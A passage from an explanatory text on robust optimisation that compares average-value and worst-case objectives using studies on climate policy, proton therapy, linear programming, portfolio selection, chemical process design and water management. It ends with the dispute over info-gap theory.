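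The choice of objective sometimes makes little difference. McPhail and colleagues cite work by Lempert and Collins that got similar results from maximising expected utility, a precautionary rule and a rule based on regret. In climate policy, the choice makes a large difference. Drouet, Bosetti and Tavoni (2015), in *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report*, asked how much carbon dioxide the world should emit between 2010 and 2100. They combined three sources of uncertainty from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change: the cost of cutting emissions, the response of the climate, and the economic damage from warming. They used rival models for each source, such as three formulas for how damage grows with temperature.

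One study chose a carbon budget under each of three criteria. Expected utility averages over all outcomes and models, with equal weight on each model. Maxmin expected utility averages over outcomes within each model, then uses the model with the lowest average. Plain maxmin uses the worst level of consumption per person across all outcomes and models.

The chosen carbon budgets differed between criteria by 500 to almost 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, which corresponds to 0.25 to 1 °C of warming. This effect is as large as that of the discount rate, which economists have debated for much longer. A budget consistent with 2 °C never seemed optimal under expected utility, the usual criterion in cost-benefit studies of climate change, but it was optimal under some versions of the other criteria. Moving from expected utility to maxmin expected utility made policy significantly stricter,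 mainly because estimates of damage differ between models.

Plain maxmin never chose a lenient budget, but it also avoided the strictest ones, so it was less extreme than its reputation suggests. The worst case is severe climate damage under a lenient budget and a ruinously expensive transition under a very strict one. The worst-case budget has to limit both, much as x = 5 balances two opposite errors in the squared-loss example. If a planner considered only climate damage, the same rule would choose a much stricter budget. Drouet and colleagues also note that their damage estimates leave out some of the potential harm, so including the rest could change the chosen budget.

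The third contrast comes from robotics. Qi, Dhillon and Vladimirsky (2021), in *Optimality and Robustness in Path-Planning Under Initial Uncertainty*, consider a vehicle, such as a Mars rover, that must reach one of four sites but won't learn which one until a known time. Until then it can drive to a waypoint that will leave it well placed. Its speed varies across the map, and there is an obstacle in the way. The four sites have probabilities of 20%, 30%, 20% and 30% of being the target.

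The average-value objective picks the waypoint with the shortest expected remaining journey. The worst-case objective picks the waypoint from which the longest possible remaining journey is shortest. These waypoints are in different places, so the vehicle's initial route depends on the objective. In another example, an aircraft plans around a storm with three possible positions. Qi and colleagues found that the best average waypoint moved a good deal when the forecast changed from favouring the first position to favouring the second. A worst-case waypoint would be the same under both forecasts.

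Qi and colleagues traced the best compromises between the two objectives by capping the longest remaining journey and minimising the average within that cap. Each cap gives a waypoint, and together the waypoints form a trade-off curve. They used this curve to test two popular ways of compromising, distributionally robust optimisation and risk-sensitive optimisation. Risk-sensitive optimisation averages an exponential function of the journey time, so that long journeys weigh more heavily. The distributionally robust waypoints came nearer to the curve, but for each method, other waypoints had both a better average and a better worst case, so someone who cares only about those two measures does better to optimise them directly.

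A ceiling that must hold for every site can rule out good waypoints because of one unlikely site. Qi and colleagues therefore also allowed the vehicle to exceed its ceiling with a probability of up to 25%. In their example, with slightly different site probabilities, the best plan was to choose randomly between two waypoints, with probabilities of 39% and 61%. When there is only one limit of this kind, the best plan never needs to randomise over more than two waypoints.

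### Proton therapy and three kinds of worst case

Radiotherapy planners have argued about worst-case and average objectives. A proton beam deposits most of its energy near the end of its path, at a depth the planner can set, which spares the tissue beyond the tumour. This precision also makes the treatment sensitive to errors. If the patient lies a few millimetres out of place, or the scan misjudges how far protons travel in the tissue, the high dose can miss part of the tumour or land in a healthy organ. In the optimisation, the design is the set of intensities for thousands of narrow beams, and each scenario is one possible error. The planner minimises a penalty for giving the tumour the wrong dose and for irradiating healthy organs.

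An early comparison by Fredriksson gave an unexpected answer. Optimising the average penalty produced a dose that tailed off gradually outside the treated area, which added little to tumour coverage and exposed more healthy tissue. Optimising the worst case gave a sharper edge. Fredriksson and Bokrantz (2014), in *A critical evaluation of worst case optimization methods*, then showed that "worst case" is itself ambiguous. They planned treatment for a prostate with a prescribed dose of 60 gray (Gy, the unit of absorbed dose), with positioning errors of up to 1 cm, using three definitions:

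- The composite method finds the single error that gives the highest total penalty, so everything that goes wrong has the same cause.
- The objectivewise method finds the worst error for each goal separately, so the tumour can suffer from a shift forwards while the rectum suffers from a shift backwards.
- The voxelwise method finds the worst dose for each small block of tissue separately, and combines errors that could never happen together.

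If a plan can meet every minimum and maximum dose under every error, the three methods choose equally good plans. Their plans differ when the organs are too close to the tumour for any plan to meet all those limits.

The composite method had the best worst-case score, as expected, but it reduced coverage in easier scenarios. For instance, when the beam was shifted towards the patient's head or feet, one composite plan underdosed the prostate although the voxelwise plan did not. The voxelwise method had the best average score over the 27 scenarios in the three-dimensional test, even though it is the most pessimistic of the three. Almost every extreme shift is the worst one for some block of tissue, so the voxelwise objective takes nearly all of them into account.

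The voxelwise method's pessimism had drawbacks in other cases. In a simplified one-dimensional patient, the planners required at least 60 Gy to 90% of the prostate, and the composite plan met that requirement exactly in the worst case. The voxelwise plan covered nearly 95%, but its penalty for dose to the bladder and rectum was 21% higher. When the planners made sparing those organs a goal alongside the tumour dose, the voxelwise plan guaranteed only about 50 Gy across most of the prostate, because it allowed for combinations of errors that can't occur. The shortfall disappeared when the tumour was larger. Fredriksson and Bokrantz recommend choosing the method case by case, but they found that one of the other two methods always outperformed the objectivewise method.

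They also calculated the least favourable probabilities for each plan. For the composite method in the one-dimensional patient, all the weight fell on the two largest shifts, one in each direction. When sparing the rectum mattered five times as much as sparing the bladder, some of the weight moved to the shift that pushes the high dose towards the rectum, although that shift was no more likely than before.

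*The scenario-based generalization of radiation therapy margins* (2015) compares worst-case and average-value radiotherapy plans in deliberately difficult geometries, and warns that the worst-case method isn't meant for scenarios in hopeless conflict with each other. In Adelaide, the hopeless scenario left maximin unable to choose. In radiotherapy it can still choose, because the penalty in the worst scenario can always fall a little further. The optimiser may then give worse treatment to patients it could have treated well, in exchange for a slight improvement in a case it can't treat properly.

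A newer approach limits the probability of a bad outcome. In *Probabilistic proton treatment planning*, De Jong, Breedveld and colleagues (2026) optimise the beams to keep the chances of underdosing each block of the tumour and overdosing each block of a healthy organ below chosen levels. A fast approximation of the dose calculation lets them sample 100,000 errors for each plan. The algorithm estimates each dose percentile as the mean plus or minus some number of standard deviations, optimises the beams, then uses the samples to correct that number before the next round.

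They compared their plans with composite worst-case plans on simulated blocks of water, with a prescribed dose of 60 Gy. A plan succeeded for the tumour if at least 98% of its volume received more than 57 Gy, and failed for the organ if at least 2% of its volume received more than 30 Gy.

| Test | Chance of adequate tumour dose | Chance of excessive organ dose |
|---|---|---|
| Round tumour, tumour coverage matched | Similar | Down by 10–15% |
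| Round tumour, organ dose matched | Up by 67.5–71% | Similar |
| Horseshoe-shaped tumour around the spine | Up by 10–15% | Down by 24–28% |

On the spinal case, the probabilistic plan was better on both counts, so the worst-case plan gained nothing on one by doing worse on the other. The probabilistic plan took 7.5 to 11.5 hours to compute, against 9 to 20 minutes for the worst-case plan. The size of the improvement may be overstated, though, because De Jong and colleagues tuned the worst-case plans by hand and judged both kinds of plan by probabilities that only the probabilistic method optimised.

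### One simulator does the designing and the marking

Nearly all of these comparisons test plans under the same assumptions used to choose them. McPhail and colleagues computed all ten objectives from one set of simulated results. Huang and colleagues tested each policy in the scenarios they had used to optimise it. De Jong and colleagues drew their test errors from the same bell-shaped distributions that their method had planned for. Under those conditions, the plan chosen for its average necessarily has the best average and the maximin plan has the best worst case, apart from errors in the search. The comparisons can measure how much the plans differ and what each one gives up, but they can't show which plan would do better on a real river or in a real patient if the simulator has left something out.

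Under conditions that the designer's simulator doesn't cover, a worst-case plan might do better because it has slack, or worse because all its slack is in the wrong place. Testing this requires a second simulator or data that the designer never saw. The inventory experiments by Das and colleagues come closer to such a test, because they tested the orders on a kind of demand that the ordinary rule had not allowed for.

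The studies also cannot be combined to estimate how often the objective changes the chosen plan. Researchers choose problems that interest them, and the 2015 radiotherapy comparison used examples chosen to show the differences between methods clearly. Adelaide's 41% and the Rhine's 100% both depend on which plans were on the list, so neither figure can be used to predict the result for another problem.

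An analyst can check this for a particular problem with fairly little computation, because once a simulator has evaluated each plan in each scenario, calculating another objective takes no more runs. *How robust is a robust policy?*, which applied five objectives to a policy for making Europe's energy system more sustainable, recommends using several. It found that the most useful objectives report the mean and the spread separately, which lets the analyst see the trade-off between them. If every objective selects the same plan, the analyst should still run at least one search that scores plans by their worst case, because the original list may have left out a plan that would change the result.

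## How much does worst-case protection cost, and how can the cost be cut?

When the average and the worst case favour different plans, choosing the safer plan sacrifices some ordinary performance, a loss called the price of robustness. Some studies measure it on the average payoff and others on the payoff in the nominal scenario, the analyst's best guess of the future, and the two measures can differ a lot. In the water table, choosing C instead of A lowers the mean payoff of 70 by 16.25 points, or 23%. If scenario 1 is the nominal scenario, the same choice lowers the nominal payoff by 45 points out of 100.

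### The last few points cost the most

The planner doesn't have to buy all the protection on offer.

| Change of design | Mean payoff given up | Worst payoff | Mean given up per point of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 2.5 | from 10 to 45 | 0.07 |
| B to C | 13.75 | from 45 to 50 | 2.75 |

Moving from B to C costs almost 40 times as much per point of protection as moving from A to B.

When the design can vary continuously, each further unit of reduction in the worst loss also adds more to the expected loss. In the squared-loss example, the expected loss is 9 + (x − 1)², and the worst loss is (10 − x)² for any x up to 5. Moving from x = 1 to x = 2 raises the expected loss by 1 and cuts the worst loss by 17. Moving from x = 4 to x = 5 raises the expected loss by 7 and cuts the worst loss by only 11.

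*Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026), a study of military placement decisions, found the same pattern by gradually enlarging an uncertainty set of probability distributions. Very small sets left the decision unchanged, so they added no robustness. The full 18% gain in robustness lowered nominal quality by 10.7%, but most of the gain came with a loss of less than 3%. *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators* (2026) studies local bodies that buy electricity for their residents. Moderate hedging against market prices made their costs less sensitive without adding much to the initial bill, while more conservative decisions about generating capacity cost more. Most of the extra cost was lost income from selling surplus power, which lower spending on capacity partly offset.

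Worst-case protection causes little loss of performance when there are many nearly optimal alternatives. *Probabilistic Modeling versus Robust Optimization* (2026), a tutorial on humanitarian logistics, shows this with delivery networks. If a network has several good routes, a planner can switch to a more resilient plan with a small delay, but if it has few, the same protection causes a large loss. The tutorial recommends that practitioners always calculate this loss, because the method alone doesn't determine it.

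### Errors of a tenth of a percent

Sometimes the nominal optimum is so fragile that its good score means little. In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) studied 90 linear programmes from NETLIB, a public collection of test problems. They found that slight errors in a problem's coefficients could make the optimal solution violate its constraints by a wide margin.

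*Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) works through one of these problems, PILOT4, which has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint requires a weighted sum of the variables to be at least 23.4. Its weights, such as −15.79081, probably come from measurements or forecasts and are unlikely to be accurate beyond three or four digits.

At the nominal optimum, the constraint's one positive term is 104,958 and its negative terms total 104,935. The difference is 23.4, exactly what the constraint requires. If every uncertain weight is wrong by 0.1% in the harmful direction, the negative terms grow by 105, and the solution falls short of the required 23.4 by about 450%.

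Ben-Tal and colleagues then tried random errors of up to 0.1%, because weights are unlikely to all err in the worst direction. The solution still broke the constraint half the time. The average violation was 125% of the requirement, and the chance of a violation above 150% was 18%. In 13 of the collection's 90 problems, errors of just 0.01% led to violations of more than 50%, and in PILOT4 the largest was 210,000%.

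Protection against errors of 0.1% raised the cost by less than 1% in all 90 problems. An optimiser will push a plan right up to a constraint for a tiny gain, so leaving a margin often raises the cost only slightly.

Ben-Tal and colleagues prefer intervals to probabilities in this case because the true coefficients of PILOT4 are fixed numbers that the analyst doesn't know, and nobody has a sensible way to assign them a distribution. The analyst can say only that each coefficient lies within some range of its stated value, and a worst case over those ranges needs no further assumption.

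### A budget for errors

The NETLIB errors were tiny, but when errors are larger, guarding against all of them at once can make the objective value much worse. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2001) presents a method for choosing how much protection to include.

Take a constraint Σ aⱼxⱼ ≤ b in which each of n coefficients aⱼ could be wrong by up to âⱼ in either direction. Soyster's method, from the early 1970s, replaces it with

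Σ aⱼxⱼ + Σ âⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b.

The extra sum leaves enough room for every coefficient to be wrong in the harmful direction at the same time. Bertsimas and Sim instead assume that at most Γ coefficients are wrong, so the sum needs to include only the Γ largest terms âⱼ|xⱼ|. Setting Γ = 0 gives the nominal constraint, and Γ = n gives Soyster's.

Finding the largest terms looks awkward, because they change with x. The tail average had the same difficulty, and a similar formula solves it:

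sum of the Γ largest terms = min over z ≥ 0 of { Γz + Σ max(âⱼ|xⱼ| − z, 0) }.

If the terms are 5, 3 and 1 and Γ = 2, the answer should be 5 + 3 = 8. Setting z = 3 gives 2 × 3 + 2 = 8, while z = 4 gives 2 × 4 + 1 = 9. The optimiser can choose z along with x, so the problem remains a linear programme. If some decisions must be whole numbers, standard integer-programming software can still solve it. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's earlier way of reducing Soyster's caution leads to nonlinear problems that are harder to combine with whole-number decisions.

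The solution is certain to meet the constraint if no more than Γ coefficients go wrong. It will probably meet it even if more do. When the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability of a violation is at most exp(−Γ²/2n). Bertsimas and Sim also derive a sharper bound, which is approximately 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The sharper bound gives these budgets for a violation risk below 1%:

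| Uncertain coefficients | Γ needed | Share of coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 105 | 5% |

The share falls because independent errors tend to cancel, so their total typically grows with the square root of n, while Soyster's allowance grows in proportion to n. With only five coefficients, cancellation is unreliable. If each is equally likely to be at either end of its range, all five take their worst values together one time in 32. That is more than 1%, so the planner needs full protection.

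### A knapsack, a portfolio and PILOT4 again

Bertsimas and Sim tested the method on a cargo-loading problem with 200 items, each with a value and a weight, and a total weight limit of 4,000. The weights are uncertain by 10%. Ignoring the uncertainty gives a load worth 5,592, and full protection gives one worth 5,283, which is 5.5% less.

| Γ | Bound on the chance of overloading | Value of the load | Loss |
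|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 45% | 5,585 | 0.13% |
| 25.5 | 4.2% | 5,531 | 1.09% |
| 36.8 | 0.57% | 5,506 | 1.54% |
| 59.4 | 0.002% | 5,456 | 2.43% |
| 82.0 | 0.0000005% | 5,408 | 3.29% |

The loss rises almost in proportion to Γ, but the risk falls much faster. Going from Γ = 82 to full protection increases the loss by another 2.2 percentage points and removes a risk of only about five in a billion.

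In the portfolio problem, an investor divides money among 150 stocks. Higher-numbered stocks have higher expected returns and wider ranges around them. With no protection, the investor puts everything in stock 150. With a moderate protection budget, the investor spreads the money across all the stocks. With a large one, everything goes into stock 1, which has the best guaranteed return. Bertsimas and Sim simulated each portfolio 10,000 times, setting each stock's return to the top or bottom of its range with equal probability. A return of 1.200 means each unit of money grows to 1.2.

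| Γ | Expected return | Lowest simulated return | Highest simulated return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.200 | 0.911 | 1.489 | 0.289 |
| 10 | 1.178 | 1.108 | 1.262 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 1.168 | 1.125 | 1.223 | 0.013 |
| 45 | 1.150 | 1.127 | 1.174 | 0.024 |

Raising Γ from 20 to 45 lowers the expected return by 0.018 and improves the lowest simulated return by only 0.002. It also nearly doubles the standard deviation. Full protection assumes that every stock falls at once, in which case diversification doesn't help, so the investor stops diversifying.

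The budget reduced the loss from protection much less on PILOT4. Bertsimas and Sim allowed errors of 2% in its uncertain coefficients, twenty times the errors in the 1% result above, and full protection worsened the objective by 7.11%. Accepting a 2.3% risk of breaking a constraint reduced the loss only to 6.90%, and even at a 50% risk it was 3.68%. No constraint in PILOT4 has more than 29 uncertain coefficients, so the errors cancel out little. At a risk of one in 10,000, protection worsened the objective by about 2% in the cargo problem and about 7% in PILOT4.

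These savings depend on independent errors, and errors in safety problems often aren't independent. A drought, for example, lowers every reservoir in a region. If a crash took all 150 stocks to the bottom of their ranges, the diversified portfolio would return only about 1.01, while stock 1 would still return 1.127. Bertsimas and Sim handle shared causes by applying the budget to the independent sources of error instead of to the coefficients. The number of sources then replaces n in the bound. A constraint with 200 uncertain coefficients but five independent sources of error therefore needs full protection for a 1% risk, as a constraint with five coefficients does.

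Extra knowledge can also shrink the set. *The Value of Human Expertise* (2026) adds an expert's belief about the optimal value of the nominal problem to a budget of this kind. It gives conditions under which even a loose belief improves on the original set's guarantee, provided the belief is correct.

### Breaking ties among worst-case optima

Some of the average performance lost under a worst-case objective brings no extra protection. The improved version of C yields 95 instead of 55 in scenario 1 but has the same worst payoff as the original. Maximin ranks the two equally, so an optimiser may return the original, although its mean is 10 points lower.

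Iancu and Trichakis (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization*, pointed out that ordinary robust optimisation doesn't rule out such poor choices. They call a worst-case optimum Pareto robustly optimal if no other worst-case optimum does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. The original C is not Pareto robustly optimal.

The remedy is a second optimisation. The analyst first finds the best achievable worst case, then picks the design with the highest average among those that reach it. If every scenario has some weight in that average, no rejected design can dominate the chosen one, because a dominating design would have a higher average. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same method for plans of many successive actions.

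*Adjustable robust treatment-length optimization in radiation therapy* (2019) explains Iancu and Trichakis's proof that, for linear problems, one additional scenario can replace the average. The scenario must lie inside the uncertainty set, not on its edge, so that it is a weighted average of any other scenario in the set and a third one on its far side. When payoffs are linear, a design that does better in some scenario and worse in none then also does better in the inside scenario. The second problem is about as hard as the first, so it adds little computation. Iancu and Trichakis report potential gains in portfolio, inventory and project-management examples.

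Exact ties are rare when the payoffs come from a noisy simulator, so an analyst can treat designs as tied when their worst payoffs are within some tolerance. In the original water table, a tolerance of 5 points makes B and C tie, and the planner then chooses B for its higher average. This choice gives up 5 points in the drought and gains 13.75 on average. It is the same as choosing the design with the highest average among those whose worst payoff is at least 45.

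### Decisions that can wait

Worst-case protection also lowers the average payoff less when the planner can leave some decisions until the uncertainty clears. If the town could wait to see which scenario occurred and then build the best design for it, its payoffs would be 100, 90, 80 and 50. The mean would be 80, higher than A's, and the worst payoff would be 50, the same as C's. In practice, the town has to build a reservoir before a drought, but it can change how it runs the reservoir during one.

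Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues (2020) give a small radiotherapy example in *Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens*. Two parts of a tumour each need a total dose of between 50 and 60. The doctors give one dose before they know the exact requirement, then take measurements and give another. Each dose must be between 20 and 40, and both parts of the tumour receive it in full. Healthy tissue absorbs a fixed fraction of the total, so the total should be as low as possible.

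| Doses the two parts turn out to need | Total if the doctors give 35, then 25 whatever they learn | Total if they give 35, then adapt | Total if they give 25, then adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 50 and 55 | 60 | 55 | 55 |
| 50 and 50 | 60 | 55 | 50 |

All three plans have the same worst case, so optimising only for the worst case gives no reason to prefer one. Adapting the second dose helps in the easier cases, as long as the first dose leaves room for it. After a first dose of 35, the minimum second dose of 20 brings the total to at least 55, even for a patient who needs only 50. Any first dose from 20 to 30 avoids this. Choosing well among tied plans therefore includes leaving room to adapt.

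Adapting can improve the worst case as well. In *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs*, Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025) studied a distillation column that separates methanol from methyl formate. Engineers must fix the column's height, diameter and heat exchanger sizes before building it. Once it is running, operators can change how much liquid they return to the column and how much heat they supply. The study's 28 scenarios combine values of the uncertain quantities, which are the load (60% to 120% of its nominal value), the composition of the mixture, and a factor describing how the two liquids interact.

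The researchers took five columns that were optimal for the nominal scenario, with different balances between capital and operating cost, and adjusted the operation of each to every scenario as well as they could. Each column still failed the purity or equipment limits in 7 to 15 of the 28 scenarios.

They then designed columns to work in every scenario, with and without adjustable operation. The table gives the ranges of worst-case capital and operating costs across the full trade-off between the two, scaled so that the highest nominal cost of each kind is 1.

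| Type of design | Capital cost | Operating cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal, ignoring uncertainty | 0.339 to 1.0 | 0.902 to 1.0 |
| Robust, adjustable operation | 0.387 to 0.969 | 0.945 to 1.052 |
| Robust, fixed operation | 0.504 to 0.740 | 1.253 to 1.459 |

Fixing the operation in advance raises the operating cost by a quarter or more, because the operators must always run the column for the most difficult mixture. Adjustable designs cost only a few per cent more than nominal ones.

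Schwientek and colleagues calculated the price of robustness by putting the robust column in the nominal scenario, letting the operators adjust it, and comparing its operating cost with that of a nominal column of equal capital cost. For columns with a high capital cost, the two operating costs were the same. For cheaper columns, the robust one cost more to run because adjustments couldn't fully make up for the compromises in its design. Robustness also raised the minimum capital cost, as the cheapest column that worked in every scenario cost 14% more to build than the cheapest nominal column.

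### Adaptive rules for a lake

Adaptation doesn't always reduce what is given up for worst-case protection. *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) uses a standard test problem in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a shallow lake. Polluting benefits the town's industry and farms, but above a critical level the lake tips into a polluted state that it can't leave without outside help. The town wants a low peak in pollution, a low risk of tipping, high economic benefit and few abrupt changes of policy. It doesn't know how fast the lake cleans itself, among other things.

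Bartholomew and Kwakkel compared a fixed schedule of releases with two kinds of adaptive rule that respond to the state of the lake, one applied every ten years and the other every year. For each kind of policy, they ran one search that optimised performance in a single reference scenario and a robust search that maximised the share of 50 scenarios in which a policy met a set threshold on each goal. They then tested the robustness of the resulting policies in 10,000 new scenarios.

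They scored each set of policies by its hypervolume, which measures how well the set does on all four goals together. Higher is better.

| Kind of policy | Robustness of the robust search's policies | Reference scenario, search for that scenario | Reference scenario, robust search | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 0.058 | 0.283 | 0.053 | 81% |
| Rule applied every ten years | 0.122 | 0.348 | 0.250 | 28% |
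| Rule applied every year | 0.190 | 0.361 | 0.237 | 34% |

The adaptive rules were clearly more robust. They also lost less in the reference scenario, but this advantage disappeared in four harder scenarios that Bartholomew and Kwakkel picked for each kind of policy. There, the robust ten-year rules scored 74% to 97% below the best set from the other searches. The robust yearly rules scored at least 76% below it in three scenarios and above it in the fourth. The fixed schedules did no worse, scoring 22% to 74% below it in three scenarios and above it in the fourth. Bartholomew and Kwakkel conclude that adaptive policies improve robustness but don't reduce the performance given up for it.

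The losses may look larger than they are because the robust search returned only 7, 6 and 22 policies for the three kinds, compared with 90, 48 and 110 from the search for the reference scenario, and a small set usually covers fewer combinations of the four goals. The robust search also needed far more computing, with 50 times as many model evaluations per run for the adaptive rules.

Two differences probably explain why the column gave a better result than the lake. Operators of the column know the scenario and can choose the best settings for it, whereas the lake rule is fixed in advance and responds only to the pollution level. The robust search for the lake also did not reward policies for doing better than its thresholds required, so it did not favour those that also did well in the reference scenario. A second optimisation among equally robust policies might have recovered some of the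 performance lost in that scenario.

### Scoring each design under the other objective

The price of robustness is how much worse the robust solution scores than the nominal solution under the nominal objective. It doesn't measure how much protection the planner gains. *Robust Maximum Capture Facility Location under Random Utility Maximization Models* (Dam, Ta and Mai, 2023) therefore also compares the two solutions under the worst-case objective, and calls the difference the value of robustness. Both calculations for the water table follow, with the average as the nominal objective.

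| Design | Mean payoff lost, compared with A | Worst payoff lost, compared with C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 80% |
| B | 3.6% | 10% |
| C | 23% | 0% |
| D | 43% | 20% |

Dam and colleagues applied the test to a firm choosing sites for new shops to attract as many customers as possible from a competitor. Each district has five types of customer with different preferences, and the firm's estimate of each type's share may be wrong. The uncertainty set contains every mix of customers within a chosen distance of the estimated mix.

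On one of three data sets, with a standard model of customer choice, the robust plan lost less on the nominal objective than the nominal plan lost in the worst case. On the other two, the losses were about equal. The amount of uncertainty made more difference. When the estimated shares could be wrong by at most 8 percentage points, the two plans gave similar results across 2,000 random mixes of customers. With larger errors, the robust plan's results varied less than the nominal plan's, and its worst results were better but its best results were lower.

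## What if the scenarios or the simulator are wrong?

A worst-case guarantee covers only the scenarios in the uncertainty set. In the table of water designs, C guarantees a payoff of 50 because it relies on large reserves. Suppose the planner never thought of a fifth scenario, in which a chemical spill contaminates those reserves and the payoffs are 60 for A, 42 for B, 5 for C and 30 for D. If the town builds C and the spill happens, it gets 5. Had the planner included the spill, the maximin choice would have been B, with a worst payoff of 42. The average-value choice is A with or without the spill.

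Leaving out probabilities doesn't make a list of scenarios neutral. *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral* points out that analyses of this kind still make assumptions about the range of each uncertain factor and whether the factors vary independently. Both assumptions affect the worst case. A planner who allows for a 40% drop in rainfall will prepare for a harsher drought than one who allows for 20%. A planner who treats rainfall and demand as independent will combine the lowest rainfall with the highest demand, even if the two never occur together.

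### Scoring the same plans on different scenarios

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, measured how much the choice of scenarios matters. They used the same shallow-lake problem as Bartholomew and Kwakkel, with five uncertain inputs. They built 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios in three ways:

- Uniform sets covered the whole range of all five inputs evenly.
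- Diverse sets clustered around four distinct futures, much as climate studies run many models on a few emission pathways.
- Targeted sets ordered each input from best to worst and paired them up, so the worst value of one input came with the worst values of the others.

When 4,611 pollution plans were scored on every set of scenarios, switching from one kind of set to another typically changed a plan's score by more than 10%. How the scenarios were spread mattered more than how many there were. Scores for peak pollution and reliability changed most, because both jump when the lake tips into its polluted state, and a clustered set can miss the conditions near the jump. Economic benefit varies smoothly, so its scores changed less.

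The plans mostly stayed in the same order. The main exceptions were under objectives that measure the shape or spread of the results, such as one-sided deviations. Reliability rankings under the best-case objective were also unstable, because almost every plan reaches 100% in some favourable scenario, so tiny differences decide the order.

This is somewhat reassuring for a planner who only has to choose from a list of options, but not for one who has to promise a regulator a minimum level of performance, because the promised level depends on the scenarios.

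That reassurance is limited because McPhail and colleagues found all 4,611 plans by optimising for a single reference scenario. They changed the scenarios only when scoring the plans, so the experiment didn't test which plans a search would have found with other scenarios. In the squared-loss example, adding one outlying scenario to the search doubled the worst-case choice from 5 to 10. McPhail and colleagues also cite an airport-planning experiment by Kwakkel and colleagues in which a fixed plan beat an adaptive one over a narrow range of future demand but lost to it over a wide range.

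### Choosing scenarios for the search

Cohen, Zeff and Herman (2021), in *How do the properties of training scenarios influence the robustness of reservoir operating policies*, varied the scenarios inside the search. They simulated the reservoirs of northern California under 97 climate projections for 2070 to 2100. For each projection, they calculated how much a policy optimised for that projection alone would improve on the present operating rules, which they called the baseline regret.

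They sorted the projections into a high-regret group, which included wet and dry futures, and two low-regret groups, one mostly wet and one mostly dry. They used about half of each group in the search and kept the rest for testing. The search adjusted 34 settings in the operating rules to maximise average performance on five goals, including flood control, water supply and hydropower.

Policies trained on 13 high-regret projections did about as well on 47 unseen projections as policies trained on all 50 training projections, and better than policies trained on the 37 low-regret ones. Training on the 13 took 9,733 computing hours, including the time to calculate the regrets, compared with 24,500 for all 50. The best policies held back water early in the irrigation season to make up for the loss of mountain snow.

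The mix of scenarios used in the search mattered more when the test futures were all wet or all dry. In wet tests, policies did best when the search had combined high-regret and wet projections, and adding dry projections made them worse. The reverse was true in dry tests.

Huang and colleagues cite this study as a warning that a few extreme scenarios can dominate a robust search. In California, the unusual scenarios improved the policies, but the search averaged over them, so no single scenario could control the result. A maximin search over the same 13 scenarios would have depended on whichever was worst. Selecting scenarios by regret also excludes those in which no policy can improve on the present rules. In Adelaide, such scenarios produced ties under maximin.

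Any search can fit its training scenarios too closely. In *Bootstrap aggregation and cross-validation methods to reduce overfitting in reservoir policy search*, Brodeur, Steinschneider and Herman note that reservoir policies tend to fit the particular sequence of floods and droughts used to train them. Their remedy builds on bootstrap aggregation, which combines the results of training on many resampled versions of the data. The problem could be worse for a maximin search, because its result may depend entirely on one drought.

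### The info-gap dispute

Sometimes a planner has a best guess about the future but no idea how wrong it could be. Info-gap theory, which the engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed for this situation, replaces the single uncertainty set with a series of sets that grow outwards from the guess. The planner fixes a minimum acceptable payoff r. The robustness of a design q is then

α̂(q) = the largest α such that R(q, u) ≥ r for every u in U(α),

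where U(α) contains every future within a distance α of the guess and R(q, u) is the design's payoff in future u. The theory favours the design with the greatest robustness. The formula has the same form as the radius that Kinnunen and colleagues maximise, except that the disturbance here is an error about the world instead of an error in building the design.

Suppose the town's best guess is scenario 1, and a drought of severity s reduces each payoff linearly, reaching the values in the table at s = 1. The payoffs are then 100 − 90s for A, 80 − 35s for B and 55 − 5s for C. The table gives the most severe drought in which each design still delivers the minimum.

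| Minimum payoff | A | B | C | Info-gap choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.33 | 0.29 | Never acceptable | A |
| 60 | 0.44 | 0.57 | Never acceptable | B |
| 30 | 0.78 | 1.43 | 5.00 | C |

Sniedovich (2007), a longtime critic of info-gap theory, proves in *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* that it is a form of maximin, although Ben-Haim describes it as radically different from existing theories. In the proof, the planner chooses α as well as the design. The payoff, evaluated at the worst future in U(α), is α if the design meets the minimum and zero if it doesn't. The payoff is therefore zero whenever U(α) contains a failure, so the planner does best by choosing the largest α for which U(α) contains none. That α is the info-gap robustness.

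Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the two rules can recommend different designs. If the planner expects droughts of severity up to 1, maximin chooses C, which guarantees 50. But if the town needs at least 60, C falls short even in ordinary conditions, and info-gap chooses B, which meets the need up to a severity of 0.57. Ben-Haim accepts that an observer could explain the choice of B as maximin by assuming the planner expects no drought worse than 0.57. But a planner who expects droughts of severity 1 isn't free to adopt that belief.

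Ben-Haim and Sniedovich are each right about a different maximin problem. Ben-Haim compares info-gap with a maximin rule in which α is fixed in advance, and *The Mighty Maximin and worst-case analysis*, on Sniedovich's website, calls that restriction the fatal error. For a planner, the name of the rule matters less than Sniedovich's other objection, that the analysis is local. A design's score depends only on how far its first failure lies from the best guess, and that guess is probably poor if the uncertainty is severe. Sniedovich proves that enlarging the full range of possible futures leaves the score unchanged.

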